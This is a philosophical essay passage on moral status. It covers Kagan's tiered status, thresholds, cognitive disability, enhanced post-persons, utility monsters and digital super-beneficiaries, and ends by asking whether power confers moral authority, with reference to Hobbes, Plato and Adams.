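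The objection is more serious for Kagan, who calls it "the problem of normal variation". Ordinary adults differ in the capacities he thinks give people their status, so it seems their status should differ too. He is not very worried by this, because he thinks the differences between people are so small compared with the gap between a person and a fly that we can ignore them in practice. If one person's status were 1 and another's 0.98, the difference would rarely affect what anyone should do. Kagan knows that many people will still object to the idea that one ordinary person counts for even slightly less than another.

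### Status in steps

To answer them, Kagan proposes that status rises in steps. His approach, which he calls "practical realism", is to judge moral rules by how well they would work for people with ordinary limits of knowledge and motivation. People could not easily remember twenty levels of status, and they would put animals on the wrong level more often as the number of levels grew. Kagan guesses that the best rules would have about half a dozen levels.

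As an illustration, he suggests putting persons at the top, followed by dolphins, whales, squid and great apes. Dogs, pigs and parrots would come next, then rabbits, cows and squirrels, then other birds, fish and reptiles, and finally insects and spiders. People would usually place an animal by its species but could make exceptions. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer, the dog should have a person's status.

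Kagan thinks that with so few levels of status, all ordinary adults would share one. On his proposal, differences in ability within any level do not affect status, so slightly cleverer fish do not outrank other fish either. It would look arbitrary if this were true only within the human range of abilities.

We would also have to decide how far apart the levels are. If each level counts for twice as much as the one below, a person's pain counts for 32 times as much as an equal pain in an insect. If each counts for ten times as much, the figure is 100,000.

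A more basic worry is that Kagan's proposal makes human equality depend on people's limitations. If a cheap brain scan could measure the relevant capacities accurately, and people could easily use the results, the best rules might rank adults after all. Kagan accepts that the number of levels depends partly on what people can manage, and that if they were bad enough at telling beings apart, the best rules would have only one level, as unitarians believe. He thinks people are not that bad at it, since they can tell a person from a fish. But many egalitarians believe that people are equal however accurately anyone can measure their capacities.

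### Thresholds

John Rawls offered a different explanation of equality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that people are equal because they have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. In his view, anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is owed equal justice, and having more of it makes no difference. Rawls called meeting this minimum a range property, which things can have equally even if they differ in the features that give it to them. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are closer to the centre.

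The bioethicist Allen Buchanan has a similar view. He thinks persons are beings that can reason about what to do and hold each other accountable for it, and that how well they do this does not affect their status.

Calling something a range property does not show that it matters morally. Being over six feet tall is a range property too, and nobody thinks it earns a person special status. A threshold at the human level also has the odd effect that a slight improvement in reasoning can transform the status of a being just below it, while an enormous improvement leaves the status of a being just above it unchanged.

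A defender of Buchanan could say that the threshold marks a change in how we can deal with a being. Once someone can understand reasons, we can justify our actions to her and ask her to justify hers, and we can deal with a cleverer person in fundamentally the same way. This explains fairly well why people owe each other equal respect. It doesn't help much in deciding how much a being's pain matters, because a being that can't give or understand reasons may still suffer as much as one that can.

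### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some humans fall below a threshold based on accountability. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses people who are conscious but whose cognitive capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals. Lowering the threshold enough to include these people would also include those animals.

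McMahan observes that most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, yet nobody suggests killing a human with lower psychological capacities than the chimpanzee's, even to save several others. He thinks no one has shown how these beliefs can both be true. He argues that anyone who campaigns for the rights of people with severe disabilities should, for consistency, accept the inconvenience of being a vegetarian. He does not conclude that people with such disabilities deserve worse care.

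One reply is that every human shares in the status of humanity as a whole. This gives the result most people want, but it makes a human's status depend on what other members of the species can do. If most dogs became persons, it would also be hard to deny their status to a dog that remained ordinary.

Kagan appeals instead to what he calls modal personhood, the fact that a severely impaired human could have been a person. He thinks this gives such humans a higher status than animals with the same capacities, though probably a lower one than ordinary adults. He adds that the best rules might give ordinary status to all but the most extreme cases, because people are not very good at judging who falls just short of being a person. But in some sense the golden retriever could also have been a person, since a vitamin could have made it one. Kagan needs a narrower sense of "could have been" that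 covers the human but not the dog.

Many people would sooner give up Kagan's theory than accept that a severely disabled person counts for less. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that McMahan thinks even firm convictions about status need scrutiny, especially when they conflict with other deeply held beliefs, and that Singer gives such convictions no presumptive weight. However, the belief that some beings have lower status is also such a conviction, and Kagan relies on it when he finds the mouse's claims absurd.

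### Status above the human level

If some beings can have lower moral status than humans, perhaps others can have higher. Kagan accepts that anyone who believes in a hierarchy of moral status must be open to this, and finds the idea humbling but not unacceptable. Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have higher status than a human.

A being might have much more of the capacities that make humans count morally, such as those for pleasure, rational thought, friendship and creative work. If a cheerful person does not outrank a gloomy one, it is not obvious why a being a thousand times more cheerful should outrank either. If humans are equal because we all exceed some threshold of capacity, such a being might be our equal too, since it also exceeds the threshold. To have higher status, it might need so much more of the capacity that it differed from us in kind.

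A being might have higher moral status than humans because it has a capacity that humans cannot even conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain, but it could never understand cryptocurrency or decide to follow an ethical rule, and humans may similarly lack some capacity that raises moral status. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can reject this possibility, but it is harder to reject for people who think that several capacities matter, because they have no clear reason to believe that humans have every capacity that matters.

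Schwitzgebel's third possibility is that some minds can't be counted one by one. He imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge them. Suppose it splits on the morning of an election and merges that evening. Giving it a hundred votes seems unfair to everyone else, but giving it one seems unfair to the copies if each is a person while it exists. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no right number, and that we might count such a being differently for different purposes. It could then sometimes have more weight than one human, even though no single copy would.

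### The dispute over enhanced persons

Some philosophers have asked whether people could raise their own moral status through genetic or electronic enhancement. Buchanan doubts it. He thinks someone whose reasoning had greatly improved would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons, which he calls post-persons, are possible, but that it would be wrong to create them.

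Agar distinguishes strong thresholds, past which no improvement in a being's capacities raises its status, from weak ones, past which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A weak threshold is like the entry requirement for an intermediate class at a language school. Students of varying ability share the class, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all existing adults could have the same moral status, and far more capable beings a higher one. The equality of existing people therefore does not show that Buchanan's threshold is strong. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that people who base status on respect are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

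Buchanan also thinks that persons are inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. Agar answers with McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant if that were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If saving a thousand people could justify sacrificing one ordinary person, it might take saving a million to justify sacrificing a post-person.

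Buchanan is not convinced that post-persons would have a higher moral status without an account of what would give it to them. Agar replies that we should not expect to have such an account. If the higher status depends on some form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning would be capable of it, and so would already be a post-person. He thinks we should defer to beings with greater cognitive abilities, much as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it seems absurd to him.

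Agar expects these beings to say they have a higher status. People already recognize three levels of status: rocks (which have none), sentient animals, and persons. Since there is no limit to how much practical reasoning could improve, he thinks there are probably higher levels.

This is weak evidence, and Agar compares it to inferring intelligent life elsewhere from life on Earth. A unitarian would not accept that there are three levels. She recognizes only one step, between things that don't count and beings that do, which is too few to establish a pattern. The comparison with mathematics is also doubtful, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs and gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1. By Agar's own account, ordinary people could not follow the post-persons' reasoning, and post-persons would benefit from being believed.

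Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even if they always behaved morally. At present, it is wrong to kill one person in a medical experiment to benefit others. This might be because persons can reason, in which case it would also be wrong for post-persons to kill ordinary people this way. Or it might be because no one involved has a higher moral status than the person killed, in which case ordinary people would lose this protection once post-persons existed. Agar favours the second explanation, because people think it is acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys for the sake of human patients. But these examples fit the first explanation equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys have the kind of reasoning that Buchanan thinks gives persons their status.

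Agar also doubts that ordinary people would get much in return for these sacrifices. Researchers use monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it before a human patient. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so the comparison should be with a world where people treat animals only as morality allows. Animals might not be worse off in that world than in a world without people.

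Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be justified even if ordinary people were worse off. He imagines an observer who must decide whether to bring people into a world that contains only animals. The animals' lives would get worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. This argument will mainly persuade readers who think that adding good lives makes the world better. Without relying on that view, Douglas also suggests that if existing people became post-persons, they would themselves benefit, partly because it would be harder to justify sacrificing them. In a separate paper, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) rejects Buchanan's response to worries about enhancement, but argues that enhancement need not make the overall distribution of immunity to harm any worse.

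Even if Buchanan is right that nothing can have higher moral status than a person, a being with equal status could in practice deserve priority over ordinary people because it has more at stake, as Schwitzgebel notes. If an enhanced person would gain ten times as much as an ordinary one from the last dose of a medicine, a unitarian who adds up welfare would give it to the enhanced person, just as she would help Singer's cancer patient before the mouse.

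## Beings who gain far more than humans from the same resources

If we always gave resources to whoever would benefit most, one person could end up with everything. Giving the last dose of a medicine to the patient who would gain most from it sounds reasonable, but the same rule would also give her every other dose, and every meal, coat and house, if she would gain most from those too.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, used a being like this to argue against utilitarianism. Whenever others make a sacrifice for his "utility monster", it gains enormously more than they lose. The argument is:

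1. If only the size of benefits matters, we should sacrifice everyone else to a being that always gains more than they lose.
2. We should not do this.

So the size of benefits is not all that matters.

This argument allows size to matter a great deal. A doctor who accepts it can still treat the worse of two pains first.

Nozick brought up the monster while discussing a position on animals that he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but never or hardly ever to sacrifice a person. He pointed out that people might be to animals what the monster is to people. If diners always gained far more from a chicken dinner than the chicken lost, this position would let them eat almost every chicken, and he thought that might make animals too subordinate to people.

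### Whether anyone can imagine the monster

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He thought that nobody could imagine such a life even dimly, and that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine.

Parfit then described a case that involves only familiar kinds of life. A vast population has lives barely worth living, with nothing bad in them but little that is good. Slightly more than a hundred million people with a welfare of 1 each have a larger total than a million people with a welfare of 100 each. The extra happiness comes from the number of lives, not their quality. Parfit called the larger population another utility monster because maximizing total happiness would mean preferring it to the smaller one.

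Few people can picture a hundred million lives either. We can understand that enough small amounts add up to a large one without picturing them all, but we can also understand the claim that one being gains more than everyone else loses without knowing what its bliss is like. Parfit's reply therefore gives us good reason to be less confident in our reaction to the monster, but it does not show that the case is useless.

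In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) suggests that readers imagine a creature only somewhat happier than a human and rightly judge that it would be terrible to sacrifice everyone to it. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would reduce total welfare, so this judgment is not an objection to utilitarianism. He thinks there may be a limit to how good one life can be. It seems irrational to give up fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more and instant death, which suggests that a hundred years are not twice as good as fifty. One explanation is that most people's main projects fit into a normal lifespan. But someone might refuse the gamble only because she dislikes risk, so refusing it is weak evidence for a limit.

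### How a being could become a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, and a "super-patient" if it has higher moral status than a human. They avoid the word "monster" because it could offend beings that merely have great needs or very good lives. If a unit of electricity gives a human 1 unit of welfare, a being that gains 1,000 units from it is a super-beneficiary, and a being that gains 1 unit that counts for 1,000 times as much is a super-patient. Multiplying status by welfare gives 1,000 in both cases, but philosophers disagree about whether superhuman status is possible, so Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries and list nine ways in which digital minds might become them.

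Three of these work through experience:

- **Hedonic skew:** A digital mind could spend more of its time enjoying pleasures that humans already know. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures, but designers might leave out these limits.
- **Hedonic range:** Its pleasures might be more intense than any human's. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and a designed mind need not have this imbalance.
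- **Subjective speed:** A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human brain could fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year.

Two other ways to gain more from the same resources involve preferences. Designers could give a mind preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. They might also give it superhumanly strong preferences, but what this would mean is unclear without a common scale for different minds. The easily satisfied preferences are a problem mainly for desire theorists who count every desire. Heathwood could ask whether the idea of fourteen stars really appeals to the mind, though its designers might be able to make it appealing.

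Numbers could matter as well, because people can copy software quickly and digital minds might soon outnumber humans. Digital minds might also need far fewer resources to stay alive. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

The remaining routes are objective goods and mind size. A digital mind might have deeper friendships or greater achievements than any human. As for size, suppose one large mind costs as much as ten small ones. If it has twenty times the welfare of a small mind, the money produces more welfare when spent on the large mind, but if it has only five times the welfare, the ten small minds are better. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

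A post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticizes the list for conflating individual and collective gains. Suppose a million digital minds and a thousand humans each get 1 unit of welfare from 1 unit of resources. The digital minds have far more welfare in total, but none of them is a super-beneficiary, and as a group they are no more efficient than the humans. Being easy to copy doesn't make a mind more efficient, though having low running costs does.

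This is a fair criticism of the list, but a million ordinary claims can still outweigh a thousand. The distinction matters most on views like Scanlon's, which compare people's complaints one at a time. On his view, digital minds would not outweigh a human merely by being numerous, but a single mind with enough at stake might.

The post's author also doubts several of the routes. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and stop doing anything else. A hedonist could still count this as an excellent life, but an objective list theorist who thinks the best lives have a balance of goods could not. The author suspects that the most intense pleasures of every conscious mind are equally intense. A commenter replies that someone could copy a human brain and change it step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. Mogensen, among others, questions whether a faster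 mind gains more welfare by living more subjective years.

### Claims on public money and votes

Many non-utilitarians think that nobody has to give everything they own to whoever would gain most from it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these people still have reason to worry about super-beneficiaries, because most non-utilitarians accept that the state should help people in need without discriminating.

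Suppose a country divides 1,000 units a year equally among its residents. A human needs 10 units to survive, and a digital mind needs 0.1. If the country has 50 humans, each gets 20. If 9,950 digital minds join them, everyone gets 0.1, which is enough for a digital mind but only a hundredth of what a human needs. The digital minds would also have 99.5% of the votes.

The Arb Research post answers that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra money because they need more, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. Paying each resident according to need would work for up to 5,000 digital minds, because they would need 500 units and the humans another 500. With 9,950 digital minds, however, the residents would need 1,495 units in total, and the country would have to leave some needs unmet. The 10 units that one human needs could instead keep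 a hundred digital minds alive.

The country could prevent this by limiting how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would restrict it. They might require parents to first set aside enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not be discriminatory, but it would not affect the minds that already existed.

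People could also decide not to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who thinks it important to create good new lives may consider this a terrible loss. Others follow Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But, as the Arb Research post points out, someone can think that creating happy people is neutral without thinking that an act is good only if it benefits a particular person. Someone with this view could have a reason to prevent future suffering but no reason to create super-beneficiaries.

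### Giving humans one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a future with super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They think a utilitarian would consider C about 99.99% as good as B, and that C might be at least 90% as good for humans as A.

The first figure is right if super-beneficiaries' welfare always rises in proportion to their resources. They would then lose one ten-thousandth of their welfare, and the humans' welfare would make up a little of the loss. The loss could still be large in absolute terms. If all the resources could support a million billion excellent lives, 0.01% of the resources could support a hundred billion. A strict utilitarian who was free to choose would therefore choose B.

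She might accept C if the alternative were a conflict that either side could win. If A is almost worthless to her compared with B, an even chance of A or B is worth about half as much as B, while C is worth 99.99% as much. For humans, an even chance of getting everything or nothing is worth half as much as A, while C might be worth 90% as much, so both sides would do better to agree on C. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend C as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

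The 90% figure for humans depends on enormous wealth. If humanity had to live on 0.01% of its present income, someone with £30,000 a year would have £3. With the same number of humans, total income would have to grow ten-thousandfold to restore the £30,000.

Whether C is as good as A for humans also depends on how much people benefit from further wealth. The Arb Research post notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain this step. Suppose human welfare stops rising once someone has a thousand times as much wealth as a well-off person has now. Then C is as good as A for humans if total wealth per human is at least ten million times what a well-off person has now.

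Suppose instead that welfare never stops rising, and each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 point to a life that starts at 0, or barely worth living. C always gives humans 4 points fewer than A, because 0.01% of the resources is four tenfold cuts. If A would give each human 10⁸ times the starting amount, A is worth 8 points and C is worth 4, half as much. At 10²⁰ times the starting amount, C is worth 80% as much as A, and it reaches 90% only at 10⁴⁰ times. The claim is plausible if human welfare has a ceiling, but much less so if people keep finding ways to benefit from more wealth. Bostrom himself suggested in an earlier paper that they might.

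Humans could ask for more than 0.01%. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list several possible minimums, starting with a fantastically good life for everyone. Another is at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources per person, which is 0.0008% for eight billion people, well under 0.01%. They think the case is weaker for giving existing humanity a significant fraction, such as 10%, which would leave the utilitarian with about a tenth less of what she values.

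The reasons for making the agreement may also no longer apply once super-beneficiaries exist, since they could still do far more with the last 0.01% of resources than humans could. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating mostly digital minds that want to keep the agreement, and compare this to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family at some expense. Some people would object to designing minds to accept a smaller share, as they would object to genetically engineering obedient children. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers may have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it may have no natural ones.

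### Rights against being sacrificed

The compromise gives humans a share but doesn't establish whether they are entitled to one. Nozick's own answer to the monster example was that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even for a greater total good. Essential Scholars (2022) connects the example with his belief that persons are inviolable. Nozick thought it unacceptable to make one person suffer merely to spare another slightly greater suffering, so he would have opposed sacrificing people to the monster.

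Rights of this kind protect people's lives, and perhaps their property, but they don't determine who should get resources that nobody owns yet. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources are in outer space. Humans could keep everything they have now and still have no claim to any of those resources. A charity with a large sum to distribute would not violate anyone's rights by giving all of it to super-beneficiaries.

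### Priority to the worse off

A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, can object to giving the monster resources even when nobody has a right to them. Suppose the moral value of someone's welfare is its square root. Taking 9 units of welfare from a person at 25 reduces the value from 5 to 4. Giving 100 units to a monster at 10,000 raises the value only from 100 to about 100.5, so the transfer makes things worse. But if the monster gained 2,100 units, the value would rise from 100 to 110, and the transfer would make things better. Since we can imagine Nozick's monster gaining any amount, this kind of priority only raises the amount it must gain to justify sacrificing people.

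Absolute priority would rule out the sacrifice, because it holds that even a tiny benefit to the worst off outweighs any benefit to those better off. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* treats this as too extreme, and Chappell's example shows one reason why. He imagines a monster that cannot die and is in constant agony throughout an extremely long life. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get all the resources if nobody owns them yet.

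Chappell infers that letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's is not necessarily wrong. If that is right, people may object to Nozick's monster mainly because it is already well off. A prioritarian has even more reason than a utilitarian to help the miserable monster, because it is worse off than everyone else. Chappell credits Theron Pummer with the point that this extra priority could justify imposing great harms on other people to give such a being the slightest relief.

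Suppose a utility monster's welfare is −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten resources can give the monster 2 units or anyone else 1. Giving the monster all ten leaves everyone at −200, a total gain of 20. Sharing them equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, a total gain of 11. Some people prefer the equal division, but Chappell thinks it is unfair to the monster, because the monster needs the resources more and gets more from them.

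His case is less convincing when the resources already belong to other people. He considers whether all humans, if they had only a few years left, should die early to relieve the monster. He admits this is much less obviously right, though he thinks a utilitarian can defend it as refusing to favour those who happened to start with the resources. Many people will think the humans' rights are a good reason to refuse.

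The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* notes that writers on prioritarianism generally consider only human persons. Extending the view to other beings would favour mice over humans, as in Kagan's example, because mice have lower welfare. Dividing each being's welfare by its status to avoid this might favour super-beneficiaries instead. If a super-beneficiary had a welfare of 10,000 and 1,000 times a human's status, its adjusted welfare would be only 10, and it would have priority over a human with a welfare of 50.

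### Priority for groups

Prioritarians face another problem when super-beneficiaries don't yet exist. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who each have a hundred times as much welfare. Suppose we give priority to the worse off by counting the square root of each being's welfare. A human with a welfare of 100 then contributes 10. Each replacement has a welfare of 10,000 and contributes 100, so the ten contribute 1,000. On this view the replacement makes things better, and repeating it would eventually eliminate humanity.

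Hong proposes applying priority to groups instead of individuals:

value of the outcome = g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries) + g(total welfare of humans)

Here *g* rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of welfare counts for less in a group that already has a lot. Suppose *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as humans do. The best division then gives super-beneficiaries 1,000 times as many resources as humans, who get about 0.1% of the total. If super-beneficiaries get 10,000 times as much welfare from each unit, humans get about 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

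This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the square root, which Hong chose for simplicity. With a logarithm, each group gets half the resources, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. With *g*(*w*) = −1/*w*, which favours the worse-off group even more, humans get about 97% when the super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient.

The division of resources also depends on the number of groups. If humans counted as two groups under the logarithm, they would get two thirds of the resources between them. If every individual were a separate group, Hong's view would be ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belonged to one group, it would once again favour replacing humans. Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps explain large differences in welfare, and that we should also rely on our judgments about which groups deserve a share. But relying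 on those judgments assumes an answer to the original question of whether humans deserve a share.

Hong supports the idea with independent examples. Many people would not destroy the last polar bears' habitat to build a shopping mall, even if the mall increased total welfare. But Hong admits that the view has a worrying implication. Suppose a few royals live splendidly while an enormous number of people have lives barely worth living. If the larger group has more total welfare, the view can favour creating one more royal with an acceptable life over doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger group.

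Hong also holds that we can't say whether a world with super-beneficiaries is better or worse than one without them, because the two worlds contain different groups. On this view, we have no reason to create them, but once they exist, it would be worse to let humanity die out. A problem with the view is that it also implies that oppressing bald people until they become a separate group would not make the world worse overall.

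### Favouring one's own kind

Humans might instead argue that it is permissible to favour other humans, as it is for parents to favour their children, without thinking that anyone else matters less. Bostrom and Shulman agree that special obligations are compatible with equal moral status. Governments already spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. A defender of partiality could reply that it rests on a shared life rather than biology. But a digital mind that had worked as someone's assistant for twenty years might share more of that person's life than a human stranger on another continent. This kind of partiality would then favour the assistant, so it would not protect humans as such.

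Partiality also usually has limits. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle with money that could have bought medicine for a stranger, but he may not steal the medicine to pay for the bicycle. If humans were already comfortable, partiality might justify keeping some extra wealth, but it would be much harder to justify letting billions of digital minds die for lack of electricity. If humans may favour their own kind, super-beneficiaries may presumably also favour theirs when using what belongs to them.

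## Whether power makes a being a moral authority

A super-beneficiary could have the strongest claim to the executor's money without having any right to tell him how to spend it. Suppose it orders him to spend the money a certain way anyway, and could destroy his town if he refused. He would be foolish to ignore the order, but he would have the same reason to obey a gangster. If the being has moral authority, he should have some moral reason to follow its instructions even when it can't punish him.

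### Power, obedience, right and expertise

During a flood, a looter with a gun can make a shopkeeper open her till, so he has power over her. A man in a borrowed uniform gives orders, and residents obey because they think the council appointed him. He has de facto authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) attributes this kind of authority to a state that keeps public order and that people generally obey because many of them believe it has the right to rule. An officer the council did appoint may have that right, which would make her authority legitimate. A hydrologist who knows which street will flood next has expertise, but she can't order anyone to leave.

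Philosophers call the hydrologist a theoretical authority because her judgment is a reason to believe something, and the officer a practical authority because her directives are reasons to act. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas say they think this contrast between belief and action is the best starting point for understanding practical authority. A moral authority could be of either kind. Its judgment might be good evidence that an act is wrong, or its directives might give people new duties.

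Neither kind of authority depends on being a moral patient, as four cases show.

| | Has moral authority | Has no moral authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral patient** | A wise adult | An infant |
| **Not a moral patient** | Perhaps an oracle without welfare | A storm |

An infant's cry gives her parents a reason to feed her, but only because she is hungry. The wise adult might be a retired judge whose neighbours rightly trust her to settle their quarrels. The oracle is a device that feels and wants nothing, but has always been right about moral questions. It may be a theoretical authority, as the hydrologist is. Whether it could be a practical authority is less clear, since Darwall thinks that authority over people includes the standing to hold them accountable, and a device that cares about nothing may be unable to do that. The storm can empty a city faster than any government, but people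 leave because of the danger and have no duty to obey the storm.

### The right of the stronger

In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, argues against Socrates that justice is the advantage of the stronger. He identifies the stronger with the established government, which makes laws that serve its own interests and calls it just to obey them.

Socrates replies that rulers make mistakes. Suppose a tyrant bans foreign merchants to enrich himself, but the ban empties his treasury. Justice then requires his subjects to keep the merchants out if it means obeying him, but to let them in if it means doing what benefits him. Thrasymachus answers that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, strictly speaking, a ruler at that moment. Socrates then argues that a doctor in this strict sense aims at the patient's good, and that a true ruler likewise aims at the good of the people he rules.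 Thrasymachus objects that rulers treat their subjects as shepherds treat sheep, which they fatten to be eaten.

The retort works well against anyone who thinks that power naturally comes with concern for others, but it does not help Thrasymachus show that people should obey. If a sheep could understand why the shepherd was feeding it, it would have good reason to run away. Thrasymachus may be right that governments everywhere use the word "just" for whatever suits them, but this explains only how they get people to obey.

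Thomas Hobbes tried to derive a right to rule from power itself. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power", and not from having created people or from any gratitude they owe him. The argument has three steps:

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People give up this right and set up a sovereign by agreement, because none of them is strong enough to enforce it and trying would be dangerous.
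3. A being with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up.

So such a being keeps its right to rule and may treat people as it pleases. Hobbes found support in the story of Job, an innocent man who asks why God has made him suffer. God does not accuse Job of any sin but asks, "Where wast thou when I laid the foundations of the earth?"

The weak point in Hobbes's argument is the word "right". The Stanford entry distinguishes a ruler's liberty to issue and enforce orders from a power to impose duties on others by issuing them. In Hobbes's first step, the right can only be a liberty. If everyone has a right to rule everyone else, Ann and Ben may each try to rule the other, so neither has a duty to obey. The irresistible being keeps this same liberty. It does nothing wrong by giving orders, but others have no duty to obey them, though disobeying would be very unwise. Hobbes needed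 a further step, and in *On the Citizen* (1642) he traced the duty to obey God to human weakness. But weakness alone doesn't create a duty to obey, since the shopkeeper who is too weak to resist the looter has no duty to open the till.

Even if the argument worked, it would apply to very few beings. A being that a large enough alliance could defeat would have the same reason as anyone else to make an agreement. Hobbes also didn't think that God ruled everything under his power. He held that a ruler, properly speaking, governs by words, promises and threats, so a kingdom over animals, plants and lifeless things is only a metaphor. He counted atheists as God's enemies, not his subjects, because they recognize no words as God's.

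A powerful being might instead get its authority from people's consent, as Hobbes thought human sovereigns do. But great power makes it harder to tell whether people have consented. John Locke argued that people can consent to a government tacitly, and some of his defenders think that people do so by staying in its territory. David Hume compared such people to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. If a being's power extended everywhere, people would have no way to leave its territory at all.

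### Where a duty to obey could come from

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises about any being whose commands supposedly settle what is right. If it commands acts because they are right, they would be right without its command. It could still be a valuable guide, but only as an expert. If acts are right because it commands them, then torturing a child for fun would be right if the being commanded it. Calling the being good would also mean very little, since it would count as good whatever it wanted.

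Euthyphro has a further problem, because he believes in many gods and admits that they quarrel about what is just. If Zeus commands what Hera forbids, the same act is both right and wrong. Resolving the conflict in favor of the stronger god would make rightness depend on power.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth developed a related objection in *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*. The book opens with philosophers who think that nothing is just by nature, only by law and custom, and Hobbes was one of its main targets. According to Duncan's *Cudworth as a Critic of Hobbes*, Cudworth often quoted Hobbes and attacked views that were distinctively his. Cudworth argued that a command obliges people only if they already have a duty to obey the one who gives it. Suppose a powerful being's first order is "Obey all my orders." People have a duty to obey this order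 only if they already had a duty to obey the being, and that earlier duty must have come from something other than the order, such as a promise or a requirement of justice.

This shows that commands can't be the source of all duties. It does not quite refute Hobbes, who could say that the duty to obey an irresistible power is basic and that no command created it. Any moral theory, including Cudworth's, eventually runs out of reasons why people should keep their promises. But a basic duty to obey the strongest being is much harder to believe in than a basic duty not to torture. The duty to obey would also disappear if that being lost its power, even if nothing else about it changed.

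Robert Adams's theory avoids the conclusion about torture. In *A Modified Divine Command Theory of Ethical Wrongness* (1973), he proposed that an act is wrong if it violates the commands of a loving God. A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake, and Adams said that if God did command it, disobeying would not be wrong. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he separated goodness from obligation. On this view, things are good because they resemble God, regardless of what God commands, and God's commands only make some good acts obligatory.

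A being's moral authority may then come entirely from its goodness. We can test this by varying power and goodness separately. If two beings are equally powerful but one is loving and the other cruel, Adams's theory ties obligation only to the commands of the loving one. Now suppose that two beings are equally loving and wise, and both can make their wishes known, but one could crush a planet and the other could barely lift a stone. It is hard to see why the more powerful one's commands should bind people more.

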